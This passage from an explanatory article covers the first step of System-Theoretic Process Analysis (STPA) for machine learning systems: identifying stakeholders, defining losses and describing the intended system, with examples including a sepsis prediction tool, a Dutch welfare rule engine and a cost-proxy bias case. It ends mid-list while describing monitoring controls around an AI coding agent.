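# Defining stakeholders, the intended system and losses at the start of a safety analysis of a machine learning system

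## What the first step of a safety analysis decides

A hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. Engineers do it early, while they can still change the design. They first used it on military equipment in the 1940s, and later on spacecraft, airliners, nuclear power plants and medical devices. More recently, researchers have tried it on machine learning (ML) systems, whose software learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

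The older methods look for failures. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), the analyst breaks a system or process into components or steps, lists the ways each could fail, and scores each failure for risk. Fault tree analysis works back from an accident to the events that could combine to produce it, which are still mostly failures. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the harm and does not assume that anything has to fail. Before looking at any component, the analysts ask which losses stakeholders could not accept, then work backwards to the conditions and decisions that might cause them. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the method, and later work on ML largely follows it.

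The two approaches can find some of the same risks. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image product. FMEA produced a list of possible failures with a risk score for each, and STPA produced a list of unsafe decisions and the safety requirements that would rule them out. Both methods identified social and ethical risks, although neither was designed to find them.

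### Accidents in which no part fails

STPA is based on the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), a theory of accidents that Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. Its central claim is that safety depends on how hardware, software, people and organisations interact, so it cannot be established by examining the parts one at a time. Analysing parts separately and adding up the results works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and do not influence each other through feedback. Older electromechanical equipment met these conditions closely enough, but software-heavy systems often do not. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, also separates safety from reliability. A component fails when it does not meet its requirements, but a chemical plant can meet its production requirements for years while releasing toxins into the neighbourhood.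 STAMP therefore treats safety as a problem of controlling the system's behaviour so that it stays within limits.

One of the handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost on 3 December 1999. The likely sequence began when the legs unfolded during the descent, as planned, and the movement caused sensors in the legs to send a brief false signal. The onboard software then treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines about 40 metres above the ground. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) goes through these events one by one, finds each within its specification, and concludes that no single component failed.

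The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a Special Review Board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, expresses little doubt about the engine shutdown. But the lander sent no data during its descent, and the board could not rule out other causes. According to NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000), no requirement told the programmers to clear false signals before relying on the sensors. The sensors were also miswired during the system test because of a design error, and the engineers did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring. So "no component failed" is true only in the narrow sense that the software met its written requirements.

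An older method had also identified the danger. Before the landing, a JPL team drew up a fault tree that included a premature touchdown signal, but the contractor's account of the software satisfied them. This conflicts with the handbook's claim that analysis by decomposition cannot identify such causes. The accident still supports the theory's main point, because sturdier legs or a more dependable computer would not have saved the lander. The flaw was that the designers had not fully specified how the legs and the computer would work together.

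Leveson and Thomas also report that, in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the accident scenarios that traditional methods found, and more, at much lower cost. They developed the method, and they refer readers to workshop presentations for the evidence. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to ML-powered software, describes the method as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) makes the more modest claim that STPA complements traditional techniques by covering the interactions that AI adds. Use of STPA is spreading, and according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), it has recently extended to frontier AI systems.

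### The four steps, and the order of work in the first

An STPA analysis has four steps:

1. The analysts define the purpose of the analysis, meaning the losses they want to prevent and the system they will examine.
2. They model the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands whom and what feedback comes back.
3. They identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context because a controller gives them, withholds them, mistimes them, or applies them for too long or too short a time.
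4. They write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a safe one might not take effect.

Leveson and Thomas point out that the second and third steps are the same whatever the subject. Analysts draw the same kind of diagram and ask the same questions about it whether they are worried about crashes or privacy. In the first step, they decide which of these concerns the analysis will address.

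In that step, the analysts first identify the stakeholders, who are the people, groups or organisations with something of value at stake in the system. They ask what each stakeholder values and define a loss for each value. Then they draw a boundary around the system, name the hazards inside it, and derive a constraint from each hazard.

Passengers and crew are stakeholders, and they value their lives. A **loss** is harm to something a stakeholder values, if the stakeholder finds that harm unacceptable. Here, the losses are death and injury. An entry on the list of losses should not name a component or a cause. "Brake failure" does not belong on the list because it is one of many possible causes of a loss.

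The **system boundary** separates what the analyst treats as the system from its surroundings. Analysts usually draw it around the things the designers can control. The **environment** is everything outside the boundary that can affect the system or be affected by it. For example, the designers of a system that keeps aircraft apart can't control the weather, so the weather is part of the environment.

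A **hazard** is a state of the system that, together with worst-case conditions in its environment, will lead to a loss. Leveson writes this as a small formula:

Hazard + Environmental Conditions ⇒ Accident (Loss)

Two aircraft flying closer together than the minimum separation standard are in a hazardous state. On a clear day with alert pilots they may pass each other safely, and in thick cloud they may collide. Because the definition of a hazard refers to "worst-case" conditions, the analyst doesn't have to estimate how often there will be cloud. It is enough that some plausible set of conditions would turn the state into a loss. A hazard must also be a state the designers never want, so "aircraft in flight" doesn't qualify, even though it could end in a crash, because aircraft are meant to fly. Finally, a hazard must be a state of the system. People in aviation often call a mountain in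 the flight path a hazard, but in STPA the hazard is the aircraft flying too close to the mountain, which the designers can do something about.

A **system-level constraint** is a condition the system must satisfy to prevent a hazard, and the analyst usually gets it by inverting the hazard. Some constraints specify what must happen if the hazard occurs. Neither kind should prescribe a device, because an analyst who writes "install a collision avoidance system" at this stage has chosen a solution before anyone has compared the alternatives.

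| Entry | Wording | Traces back to |
|---|---|---|
| Loss L-1 | Loss of life or injury to people | What passengers and crew value |
| Hazard H-1 | Aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight | L-1, among other losses |
| Constraint SC-1 | Aircraft must satisfy minimum separation standards | H-1 |
| Constraint SC-3 | If aircraft violate minimum separation, someone or something must detect it and prevent a collision | H-1 |

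### An ML model and an ML system

Before applying these terms to machine learning, analysts have to be clear about what they are analysing. An **ML model** is the trained component, which takes an input and returns a prediction, a score, a picture or some text. An **ML system** also includes the data, software, people and procedures around the model. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which presents PHASE, a guideline for using STPA on ML, notes that the European Union's AI Act also distinguishes models from systems. Official definitions of a system can be narrower than a safety analysis needs. The OECD definition, which the paper adopts, describes a "machine-based system" that infers outputs from inputs, and does not mention the person who reads the output and acts on it.

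That person matters a great deal in one of their case studies, in which developers in the Netherlands are designing a tool to predict late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in premature babies before any clinician suspects it. The tool uses linear regression, one of the simplest kinds of ML model. Its warning is meant to prompt early testing, and a clinician makes the final decision.

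When this model runs on old patient records, its errors don't harm any babies. Losses become possible when a ward starts using its output. A clinician who has come to depend on the warning may wait when none appears, and a false alarm may put a healthy baby through needless tests. How much damage an error does depends on whether the staff keep up their own watch and how quickly they can get test results, and the model's accuracy figure measures neither. In another of the case studies, the model sets insulin doses inside an artificial pancreas with no clinician in between, so an error can affect the patient's body directly.

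Leveson makes the same point with an automatic door. Wherever it is installed, the door might close on someone. In a building, another hazard is that people cannot get out during a fire, so the door should open whenever anyone tries to open it. On a train, that behaviour would let people open the door between stations. An engineer who studied only the door mechanism could not tell whether to build in that behaviour.

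Some losses occur before anyone uses the model. Artists have raised concerns that developers train image generators on their work, and Rismani and colleagues include this among the harms people fear from such models. This harm comes from how people collected the data, which is part of the system around the model, so a test of the finished model's output could easily miss it. Testing models is still worthwhile, but people may be harmed even if the model does well.

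### Why later steps cannot easily make up for the first

Every result in STPA traces back to a loss. Suppose an air traffic controller clears one aircraft to climb through the path of another. The clearance is an unsafe control action because it leads to hazard H-1, which in turn leads to loss L-1. A loss scenario then explains why the controller might give that clearance, perhaps because the position on the screen was out of date, and the designers respond to the scenario. Because of these links, a team that ranks its losses has largely ranked its findings too. *E-LENS* (2025), a proposal for assuring that AI systems meet ethical requirements, cites as one advantage of STPA that reviewers can trace its controls to the losses stakeholders want to prevent.

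The same links make omissions hard to see. Suppose the team analysing the sepsis tool lists only death or injury to a baby as losses. A leak of the babies' medical records leads to neither, so it is not counted as a hazard. Sending the records to an outside supplier is then not counted as an unsafe control action, and nobody writes a scenario about it. The finished analysis will look complete, because every entry traces correctly to a listed loss.

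STPA is iterative, and Leveson and Thomas say that an analyst who finds an important unsafe control action with no matching hazard should consider adding a hazard. This probably corrects some analyses, but it relies on someone noticing the omission. In the third step, the analysts are looking for commands that lead to the hazards they have already listed, and nothing in that search would draw their attention to the transfer of records.

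Leveson cites an estimate by Frola and Miller that people make 70 to 80 percent of the most critical safety decisions during early concept development. A loss identified after that stage may require a design change that the project can no longer afford.

ML practitioners seem to like beginning this way. One participant in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), a study of how practitioners view safety engineering methods, welcomed "starting with the negative outcomes" as more user-oriented. Social scientists and ethicists in the same study said that the step needs in-depth value analysis and normative guidance. They have a point, because the rules for tracing apply to losses already on the list and give little help in deciding which losses belong there. The list depends first on whom the analysts ask, since a team that overlooks a group of people will probably overlook their losses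 too.

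## Deciding who the stakeholders are

Leveson and Thomas give four examples of stakeholders: users, producers, customers and operators, all of whom make the system, pay for it or work with it. They add that the losses may come from management, government regulations or customers. A team that copies these examples will probably list only people it already deals with. Leveson and Thomas also allow for others, since they accept any loss that is unacceptable to any stakeholder. But they go straight from "identify the stakeholders" to what those stakeholders value, although identifying them is often harder.

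A fuller procedure has five steps:

1. List everyone who might have something at stake, without judging yet whether they belong.
2. Mark each one as a direct or an indirect stakeholder.
3. Record what each one values, in their own words if possible.
4. Decide who will speak for those who cannot take part, and note what qualifies that person to do it.
5. Write down whom the team left out, and why.

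The last step extends advice from Leveson and Thomas, who tell analysts to document any losses they exclude. Excluding a person deserves at least as much care, because that person might have named losses the team has not thought of.

### Who tends to drop out

The people a model scores are easy to miss as stakeholders, although they often have the most to lose. A premature baby scored by a sepsis tool does not operate or buy it, and neither do the baby's parents. A loan applicant may not even know that a model is involved.

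Analysts leave out bystanders, such as a pedestrian in the path of a driverless car, because bystanders have no dealings with the system until something goes wrong. Deciding whether to include competitors is harder. A shop can lose most of its customers if a rival's search engine starts ranking it lower. The analysts might decide that losing sales to a better product is acceptable but losing them to a rigged ranking is not. They should record their reasoning whatever they decide.

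Nobody can interview future users. On the sepsis ward, they include nurses who will train after the ward adopts the tool and may never learn to spot the early signs of sepsis without it.

One way to find such people is to trace where the model's data comes from and how its output is used. Whose records did the developers train the model on? Who acts on its output, and about whom? Who gets extra work, and who gets less of something because another person gets more? It helps to ask these questions again assuming the output is wrong, since an error can affect different people. For example, a missed case of sepsis harms one baby, while a run of false alarms could delay the laboratory's work for every other ward.

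### Direct and indirect stakeholders

The distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders comes from value sensitive design, an approach that Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington have developed since the 1990s. Designers who follow it ask early on which human values a technology affects, such as privacy or autonomy, and whose values they are. Direct stakeholders interact with the technology, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it without interacting with it. Friedman's group gives the example of computerised medical records, which doctors and nurses use but which also affect the patients they describe. In one of the group's projects, office workers had a live video view of a public plaza. The researchers studied the office workers and also asked people in the plaza what they thought of the camera.

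In a safety analysis, the direct stakeholders also include those who build or run the system. The labels describe roles, not importance, so a nurse whose own baby is on the ward is both a direct and an indirect stakeholder. The labels are useful mainly as a reminder to seek out indirect stakeholders, since the team will not hear from most of them otherwise. Direct stakeholders tend to be in the project meetings already.

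For the sepsis tool, an early version of the record might look like this. The entries are illustrative.

| Stakeholder | Role | What they value | Who could speak for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward clinicians | Direct | Early warnings, few false alarms | Themselves |
| Developers | Direct | A tool that hospitals adopt | Themselves |
| Babies on the ward | Indirect | Survival, no needless tests | Parents, neonatal nurses |
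| Parents | Indirect | Their child's health, honest information | Themselves, a parents' association |
| Laboratory staff | Indirect | A manageable number of urgent samples | Themselves |
| Babies born in later years | Indirect | Staff who can still recognise sepsis unaided | Clinicians who train new staff |
| Makers of rival tools | Left out | Sales | Nobody, because the team accepts ordinary competition |

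Stakeholder lists grow quickly, and the one in a study of trail recommendations has 20 entries. Analysts can keep a long list manageable by grouping people whose interests are the same. Grouping is a mistake when it hides a conflict. For example, "Patients and families" would be a poor entry if parents and older patients disagreed about who should see the results.

### What eight people added to the analysis of a Dutch welfare tool

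STPA analysts typically consult insiders such as designers, managers and operators. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) involved outsiders as well. They studied a Dutch city, identified by a pseudonym, where caseworkers use a tool named Avola when deciding who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola is a rule engine rather than an ML model. It applies the written law through rules that legal experts have checked, and the caseworker makes the final decision. The city's public algorithm register lists 18 systems in use and labels Avola high risk.

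The researchers recruited eight people. Four worked for the city, three of them on algorithm governance and one as the product owner, who manages Avola's development and maintenance. Two worked for the municipal ombudsman, an office that mediates between residents and the city. The other two came from civil society organisations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation. The researchers treated the city's staff as direct stakeholders and the other four people as indirect ones.

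The study had five stages:

1. The researchers interviewed the four city employees.
2. They drew a preliminary map of the system from the register, internal documents and the interviews.
3. The ombudsman and civil society staff met in a workshop to discuss what they expected from the register.
4. Six of the eight participants corrected and extended the map, in two separate workshops of three hours each.
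5. The researchers merged the six maps into one and carried out the STPA.

The mapping workshops opened with a 20-minute presentation of an STPA of another welfare system. Each participant then received a worksheet of 11 questions and a large printed map, which showed mainly what the city had disclosed in the register. The questions included what was missing from the map and where participants would place themselves on it. Participants worked alone for 40 minutes and then compared notes for another 40.

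Each group added what it knew from its work. City staff filled in the political chain of command, from the aldermen who commissioned Avola up to the national parliament. Civil society staff added complaint routes missing from the register, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also asked who had taken part in the city's risk assessments and whether those assessments still applied to the current version of the software. Ombudsman staff added the least, mostly counsellors and youth organisations that residents can turn to for help. One of them described mapping as "a completely different way of thinking" from their own work, and another pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

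In their abstract, the researchers name three hazards that they could not have identified from the register alone: denial of benefits, deteriorating system performance and inability to contest a wrong decision. In the analysis, they list these three as losses and use "hazards" for the conditions that lead to them.

| Loss | Condition that could lead to it | Where the clue came from |
|---|---|---|
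| Denial of benefits | Caseworkers trust Avola too much and approve a wrong recommendation | Ombudsman staff raised the problem of out-of-date data, and civil society staff asked about pressure on caseworkers |
| Deteriorating performance | Nobody looks for patterns in the complaints, so errors stay uncorrected | Civil society staff asked how the city handles complaints and what the incident reports contain |
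| Inability to contest a decision | The register has no clear audience and omits supporting documents | Both outside groups found its entry on the risk assessments too thin |

As an example of the first row, suppose a resident's details in a government database are out of date, so Avola recommends refusing benefits to someone who is entitled to them. The caseworker could catch the error, but may be short of time, may have to justify any departure from the recommendation, and may believe that software which "implements the law" cannot be wrong. If the caseworker approves the refusal, the resident loses the money. The city presents the caseworker's final say as a safeguard in the register, but the register doesn't show how well that safeguard works.

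Documents as well as participants contributed to these results. The city gave the researchers its fundamental rights assessment of Avola, which the public can get only through a freedom of information request. Its answer to the question about error metrics was that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". An expert with the same document might have reached part of the second row without any workshops. De Troya and colleagues did not run an expert analysis for comparison, so the study can't show how much the participants contributed beyond what an expert could have learned from better documents.

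No welfare applicants took part, although they have the most at stake, and neither did any of the caseworkers who use Avola. The researchers deliberately left out the developers because the study was mainly about the register. Both civil society participants came from organisations concerned with law and open government, and they mostly raised issues about documents, accountability and complaints. An organisation of benefit claimants might have talked about rent arrears, or about people who give up and never complain.

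Six maps from one city are enough to show that a register omits something important, since one good question can reveal an omission, but not that the resulting list is complete. The finding that ombudsmen have little to add to a system map rests on two people, too few to generalize from. The participants also worked only on the map of the system, while the researchers wrote the losses themselves. The study therefore offers only indirect evidence about the first step of STPA. It suggests that outsiders notice different things, and they might have named different losses if asked.

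### Ways of finding and hearing indirect stakeholders

Analysts can use interviews to learn how people really work, and people can say in private what they would not say in front of a manager. But the analysts must already know whom to interview. They can reduce this problem a little by ending every interview by asking who else the system affects.

In a workshop, participants can question each other and the experts. De Troya and colleagues found that such questions led the safety experts to review their assumptions. But the format suits people who are comfortable with diagrams, which the ombudsman staff were not. A claimant with no experience of system maps might contribute more by describing what happened after a refusal. Workshops also take up a good part of a working day, and most claimants, unlike professionals, would not be paid for that time.

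Proxies are people who speak for an absent group. In the Dutch study, the reason for using proxies is that people can recognise an injustice without technical knowledge but often need expert help to prove it and get redress. An ombudsman has handled many such cases. Dutch municipal ombudsmen also have a formal mandate, and the city must cooperate with their investigations. Civil society organisations have no such authority and must rely on research and publicity.

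However, a proxy's view depends on who comes to the proxy. Ombudsmen hear from residents who complained, and a resident who never learned that a tool played a part in the decision has less reason to complain. Babies and future patients can only be represented by a proxy, but asking adults directly is better when the team can do so. If the team uses a proxy for them instead, it should record why.

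A language model can draft a list of stakeholders in seconds, which makes it a quick check on the first step of the procedure. For a welfare tool, a current model would very likely list applicants, caseworkers, ombudsmen and claimants' groups, already a wider range than the Dutch study recruited. A model is much less useful for the third step. It can generate plausible guesses about what claimants value, but it has no information about local facts, such as caseworkers in a particular city having to justify every disagreement with the software, unless somebody has written them down. Teams that use the same model may also end up with the same omissions, and a busy team might accept a plausible paragraph about what applicants want instead of asking them. It seems sensible to use the draft to decide whom to contact, and to mark as an assumption any value that no person has confirmed.

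### The minimum under EU law

In the European Union, some organisations will have to identify affected people whether or not they do a safety analysis. Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers (organisations that use an AI system under their own authority) to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, if they deploy a high-risk system of a kind listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. It also applies to anyone who uses a high-risk system to judge creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

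These deployers must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often. They must name "the categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected" in that specific context, and the specific risks of harm to them. They must also describe the human oversight and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products.

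This list of stakeholders is only a minimum. "Natural persons" means human beings, so a competing firm does not count. A private employer that uses a model to screen job applicants has no duty under Article 27 unless it provides a public service. Even a public hospital using the sepsis tool would probably have no such duty, because the Act classifies most high-risk medical devices under a provision that Article 27 does not cover.

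Deployers do not have to talk to the people they name. According to *Recital 96* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the explanatory passages at the front of the AI Act, deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises Article 27 for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and calls for active participation.

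The duty in Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and older guidance still gives that date. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the section that contains it. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) sets 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the same date. As of December 2026, the duty does not yet apply to anyone. Systems already in use before the new date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

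It is unclear whether Avola would count as an AI system under the Act, which is aimed at systems that infer their outputs and not at those that only execute rules people wrote. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, wants the definition read broadly, arguing that simpler systems can discriminate too.

The amendment also allows deployers to reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment where it already meets an obligation under Article 27. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine civil society organisations accept that this could avoid duplication, but worry that deployers will cite the data protection assessment and skip the rest of what Article 27 requires. Data protection assessment methods do not always identify affected groups in the way Article 27 requires, and a system can harm people without processing their personal data, for example by leaving laboratory staff with too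 many urgent samples. Much may depend on the official questionnaire. The European Commission has asked for comments on a draft in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

### A place on the list and a say in the decision

A team can follow every step of the procedure and still make every decision itself. The parents and the ward clinicians each get one row in the table, but the hospital may invite only the clinicians to the meeting where it decides whether to buy the tool. On this view, a long list makes the stakeholders look equal without giving any of them a say in the decision, and it may even make the decision look more democratic than it was.

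This is probably an accurate description of what usually happens. One of the interview questions in the Dutch study was why the city deployed Avola without "proper tools provided for evaluation, auditing, and assurance of the algorithm", a phrase quoted from the city's own assessment. Somebody had recorded the problem before the city went ahead. The difficulty also arises outside welfare offices. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, which reports on work by more than 45 specialists, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) found too few ways for the communities most affected by AI harms to take part. Some analyses of frontier AI adopt only the developer's viewpoint.

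Still, once "needless tests on healthy babies" is on the list of losses, STPA requires the analysts to look for hazards that lead to it, and anyone who wants it removed has to say so. This protects the parents only if they, or someone acting for them, can see the list. Even if the loss stays on the list, it can still rank last whenever money is short.

Stakeholders' losses should not all carry equal weight, because a baby's death matters more than a rival's lost sales. Stakeholders also want incompatible things. Clinicians who are tired of false alarms may want a less sensitive tool than parents do, and STPA does not settle whose preference should prevail. Somebody has to choose, and the analysts can at least make that choice visible by recording who proposed each loss, who ranked it and who has the power to remove it. A hospital could go further by letting the parents' association object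 before anyone drops a loss and requiring the manager who approves the tool to answer in writing.

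## Describing the intended system and where it will be used

Stakeholders can only judge what they might lose because of a system if they know what it is for and how people will use it. Parents on the neonatal ward would worry about different things if the sepsis tool ordered antibiotics by itself than if it advised a nurse. So the analysts need a written description of the **intended system**, which is the system as its makers mean people to use it, including its purpose, users, setting and assumptions. They will probably draft it alongside the list of stakeholders, since each new use brings in new people.

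### What a usable description contains

A description of the system is useful only if someone could find out that it is wrong. "Supports clinical decisions" is too vague to test because it would fit almost any hospital software. The entries below are illustrative but specific enough to check.

| Item | Entry for the sepsis tool |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Premature babies with late-onset sepsis get tests and treatment sooner than they do now |
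| What the model predicts | The chance that a blood test will confirm sepsis within 24 hours |
| Who acts on the output | The ward clinician, who may ignore a warning without giving a reason |
| People and places | Babies born before 32 weeks, in the intensive care units of two named hospitals |
| Operating conditions | Working monitors, a laboratory that is open day and night, normal staffing |
| Expected changes | Yearly retraining, new monitors next spring, staff who grow used to the warnings |
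| Foreseeable misuse | Staff treat the absence of a warning as an all-clear, or use the tool on older babies |
| Assumptions that would void the analysis if false | Clinicians keep up their own checks, and test results arrive within hours |

The purpose in the first row does not include a model, so the team can ask whether more nurses or a faster laboratory would help the babies more than a model would.

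The analysts should record whether the person who acts on the output is allowed to ignore it, and what consequences that person faces for doing so. Avola's caseworkers, for example, are allowed to overrule the output but may have to justify their decision.

For each assumption, the analysts should name a sign that would show it is false and someone to watch for that sign. The ward could count how many cases its staff suspect before the tool gives a warning. If that number falls towards zero, the clinicians have probably stopped checking for themselves, and the analysts must redo any part of the analysis that relied on those checks. If the designers can enforce a condition themselves, they should write it as a constraint rather than an assumption, because the analysts will then use STPA to look for ways it could be violated.

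### A tool that looked for sick patients and predicted their costs

The first two rows of the table are separate because a system's purpose can differ from what it predicts without anyone noticing. A well-known example is software that American health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that although the software's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, its model predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

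The study used records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

Black patients with scores at the 97th percentile had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score, an average of 4.8 against 3.8. This was because less money was spent on Black patients' care, on average $1,801 less per year than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of selected patients from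 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

Ordinary testing would have missed the problem, because the model's scores corresponded to similar costs for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 in costs and White patients $4,995. The developers had also excluded race from the inputs. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) count the case as a failure of risk perception, because the developers were worried about bias but did not see that their choice of what to predict hid that bias.

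The health systems wanted to help the patients who would benefit most, and assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. The developers then had the system predict cost as a proxy for need. A usable description would state both assumptions and the reason for believing each one, so that a doctor or a patient group could challenge them.

Predicting costs made some sense, because the programmes were partly meant to save money and similar tools across the industry also predicted costs. But if saving money was the purpose, the description should have included it, and patients might then have objected to that purpose.

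Obermeyer and colleagues also tested how much the choice of what to predict mattered. They trained new models on the same hospital's data and compared the patients each one placed in the top 3 percent. That group was 14.1 percent Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7 percent Black when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The model that predicted flare-ups was worse at finding high-cost patients, since its top group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the model that predicted cost.

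The doctors did not make up for the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but their test gives a p-value of 0.83, so the difference could easily be chance. Administrative rules also affected who enrolled, so the doctors may not be entirely responsible for the result. Still, a description that listed the doctors' judgement as a safeguard would have been misleading about its effect, even though it described the procedure accurately.

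### The framing trap

An analyst can describe a model accurately and still leave out what determines whether it causes harm. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call this the framing trap, which they define as failing to model the entire system over which a social criterion, such as fairness, is supposed to hold. Their paper is about fairness, but safety also depends on the whole system. They distinguish three frames, each broader than the one before.

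In the **algorithmic frame**, the analyst takes the data and the labels (the outcomes the model learns to predict) as given and checks how well the model's output matches the labels, including on new data. This frame adds the model's inputs, output and accuracy to the description. The hospital software looked good in this frame.

In the **data frame**, the analyst also asks where the records came from, who is missing from them, and what the label stands for. These questions would reveal the substitution of cost for need. The sepsis tool could have a similar flaw. If its developers counted every baby without a positive blood test as healthy, the model would learn partly from which babies the staff chose to test.

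In the **sociotechnical frame**, the system includes the people and institutions that use the output. This frame adds who acts on a prediction, what else they know, and what pressures they are under. Selbst and colleagues give the example of tools that estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date. A developer might guarantee that racial disparity will stay below a certain percentage if the court uses the recommended thresholds. But judges follow the recommendations only some of the time, which in effect changes the thresholds. If a judge departs from them more often for some kinds of defendant than for others, the guarantee may be worthless. What matters to defendants is whether the court releases them, sets bail or detains them, and the tool decides none of these. (The intended use of COMPAS, a well-known tool that scores defendants, is itself unclear.)

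Judges might also use the scores differently after seeing them every day for a year, so the row for expected changes should cover people as well as software.

A description cannot include everyone who interacts with a system, and Selbst and colleagues accept that trying to do so would defeat the purpose of abstraction. They recommend including at least one technical and one social element. This minimum seems too low, since a description of only the hospital software and the doctor would meet it. How much more to include depends partly on what the designers can control, which is a question about the system boundary.

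The same paper describes a **portability trap**, in which people move a tool to a setting it was not designed for. For example, a French development project sent light bulbs and generators to West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity, and the equipment failed there. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

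The row for people and places is meant to identify such moves. If a third hospital wants the sepsis tool, someone should first check every other row against that hospital. Even two courts in the same country may differ enough to need separate descriptions.

### Foreseeable misuse and the official rules

People can misuse a system without meaning harm. A nurse who treats the absence of a warning as an all-clear is using the sepsis tool in a way its makers did not intend but could easily have predicted. Analysts can find misuses by asking what a tired, hurried or over-trusting user would do, and then what someone who wanted to cause harm or save money would do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

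The EU's AI Act covers both kinds of use. Article 3 defines the **intended purpose** as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A company therefore cannot advertise a tool for one use and exclude that use in the manual. **Reasonably foreseeable misuse** is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Under Article 9, providers of high-risk systems will have to assess the risks of both.

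The provider writes the intended purpose, so it has some room to choose a convenient one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may exploit definitions and thresholds to reduce their regulatory burden. The Act limits this in two ways. Annex IV requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to state what the system is designed to optimise, which would have revealed the cost label. Under Article 25, a company that makes an existing system high-risk by giving it a new purpose takes on the provider's duties. This could apply to an employer that used a general chatbot to rank job applicants.

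The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks for a broader description, but following it is voluntary. Its AI Risk Management Framework has four functions, and the one called Map covers context. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), organisations should document:

- the intended purposes, users, settings, and relevant laws and norms
- the assumptions behind the system and its limitations
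- what the system does not know, and how people may use and oversee its output
- the scope of the application
- the likelihood and size of each impact, good or bad

By the end of the framework's Map function, an organisation should know enough to make an initial decision about whether to go ahead with the system. NIST's *Map*, a page of suggested actions, also recommends that organisations consider alternatives that do not use AI, review "off-label" uses, and expect people to reuse and misuse widely deployed tools, whatever the makers intended. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

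The guidance in ISO/IEC 42005:2025, an international standard on assessing the impact of AI systems, also includes documenting a system's purpose, its intended and unintended uses, and the environment in which an organisation will deploy it.

An STPA team can take most of its headings from any of the three, but it will probably have to add the last row of the table. NIST asks for assumptions, but an organisation could list them all without working out which ones would invalidate the analysis if they were false.

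### General-purpose models

A large language model has no single purpose to write in the first row, because the same model can draft a letter, write software for a robot or answer a medical question. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what it can do depends on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the systems around it. A company that adapts someone else's model is both a user and a producer, and there is no standard way to list who depends on whom. Analysts can deal with these problems in three main ways.

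*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wants to use Google's Gemini 2.5 model. The team could not make a convincing safety argument for general use across the company, so it limited the plan to a coding agent for product developers.

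It then wrote what it calls a "system-in-context" description. This should state what is inside the system, what is in its environment, what is out of scope, and how the system may change while the safety claim holds. RobotCorp's system contains:

- the model as the company has configured it, with its permissions
- controls that monitor the code it writes
- changes to the robots that limit the damage if harmful code gets through
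- monitoring for attacks by the agent on the company's other systems

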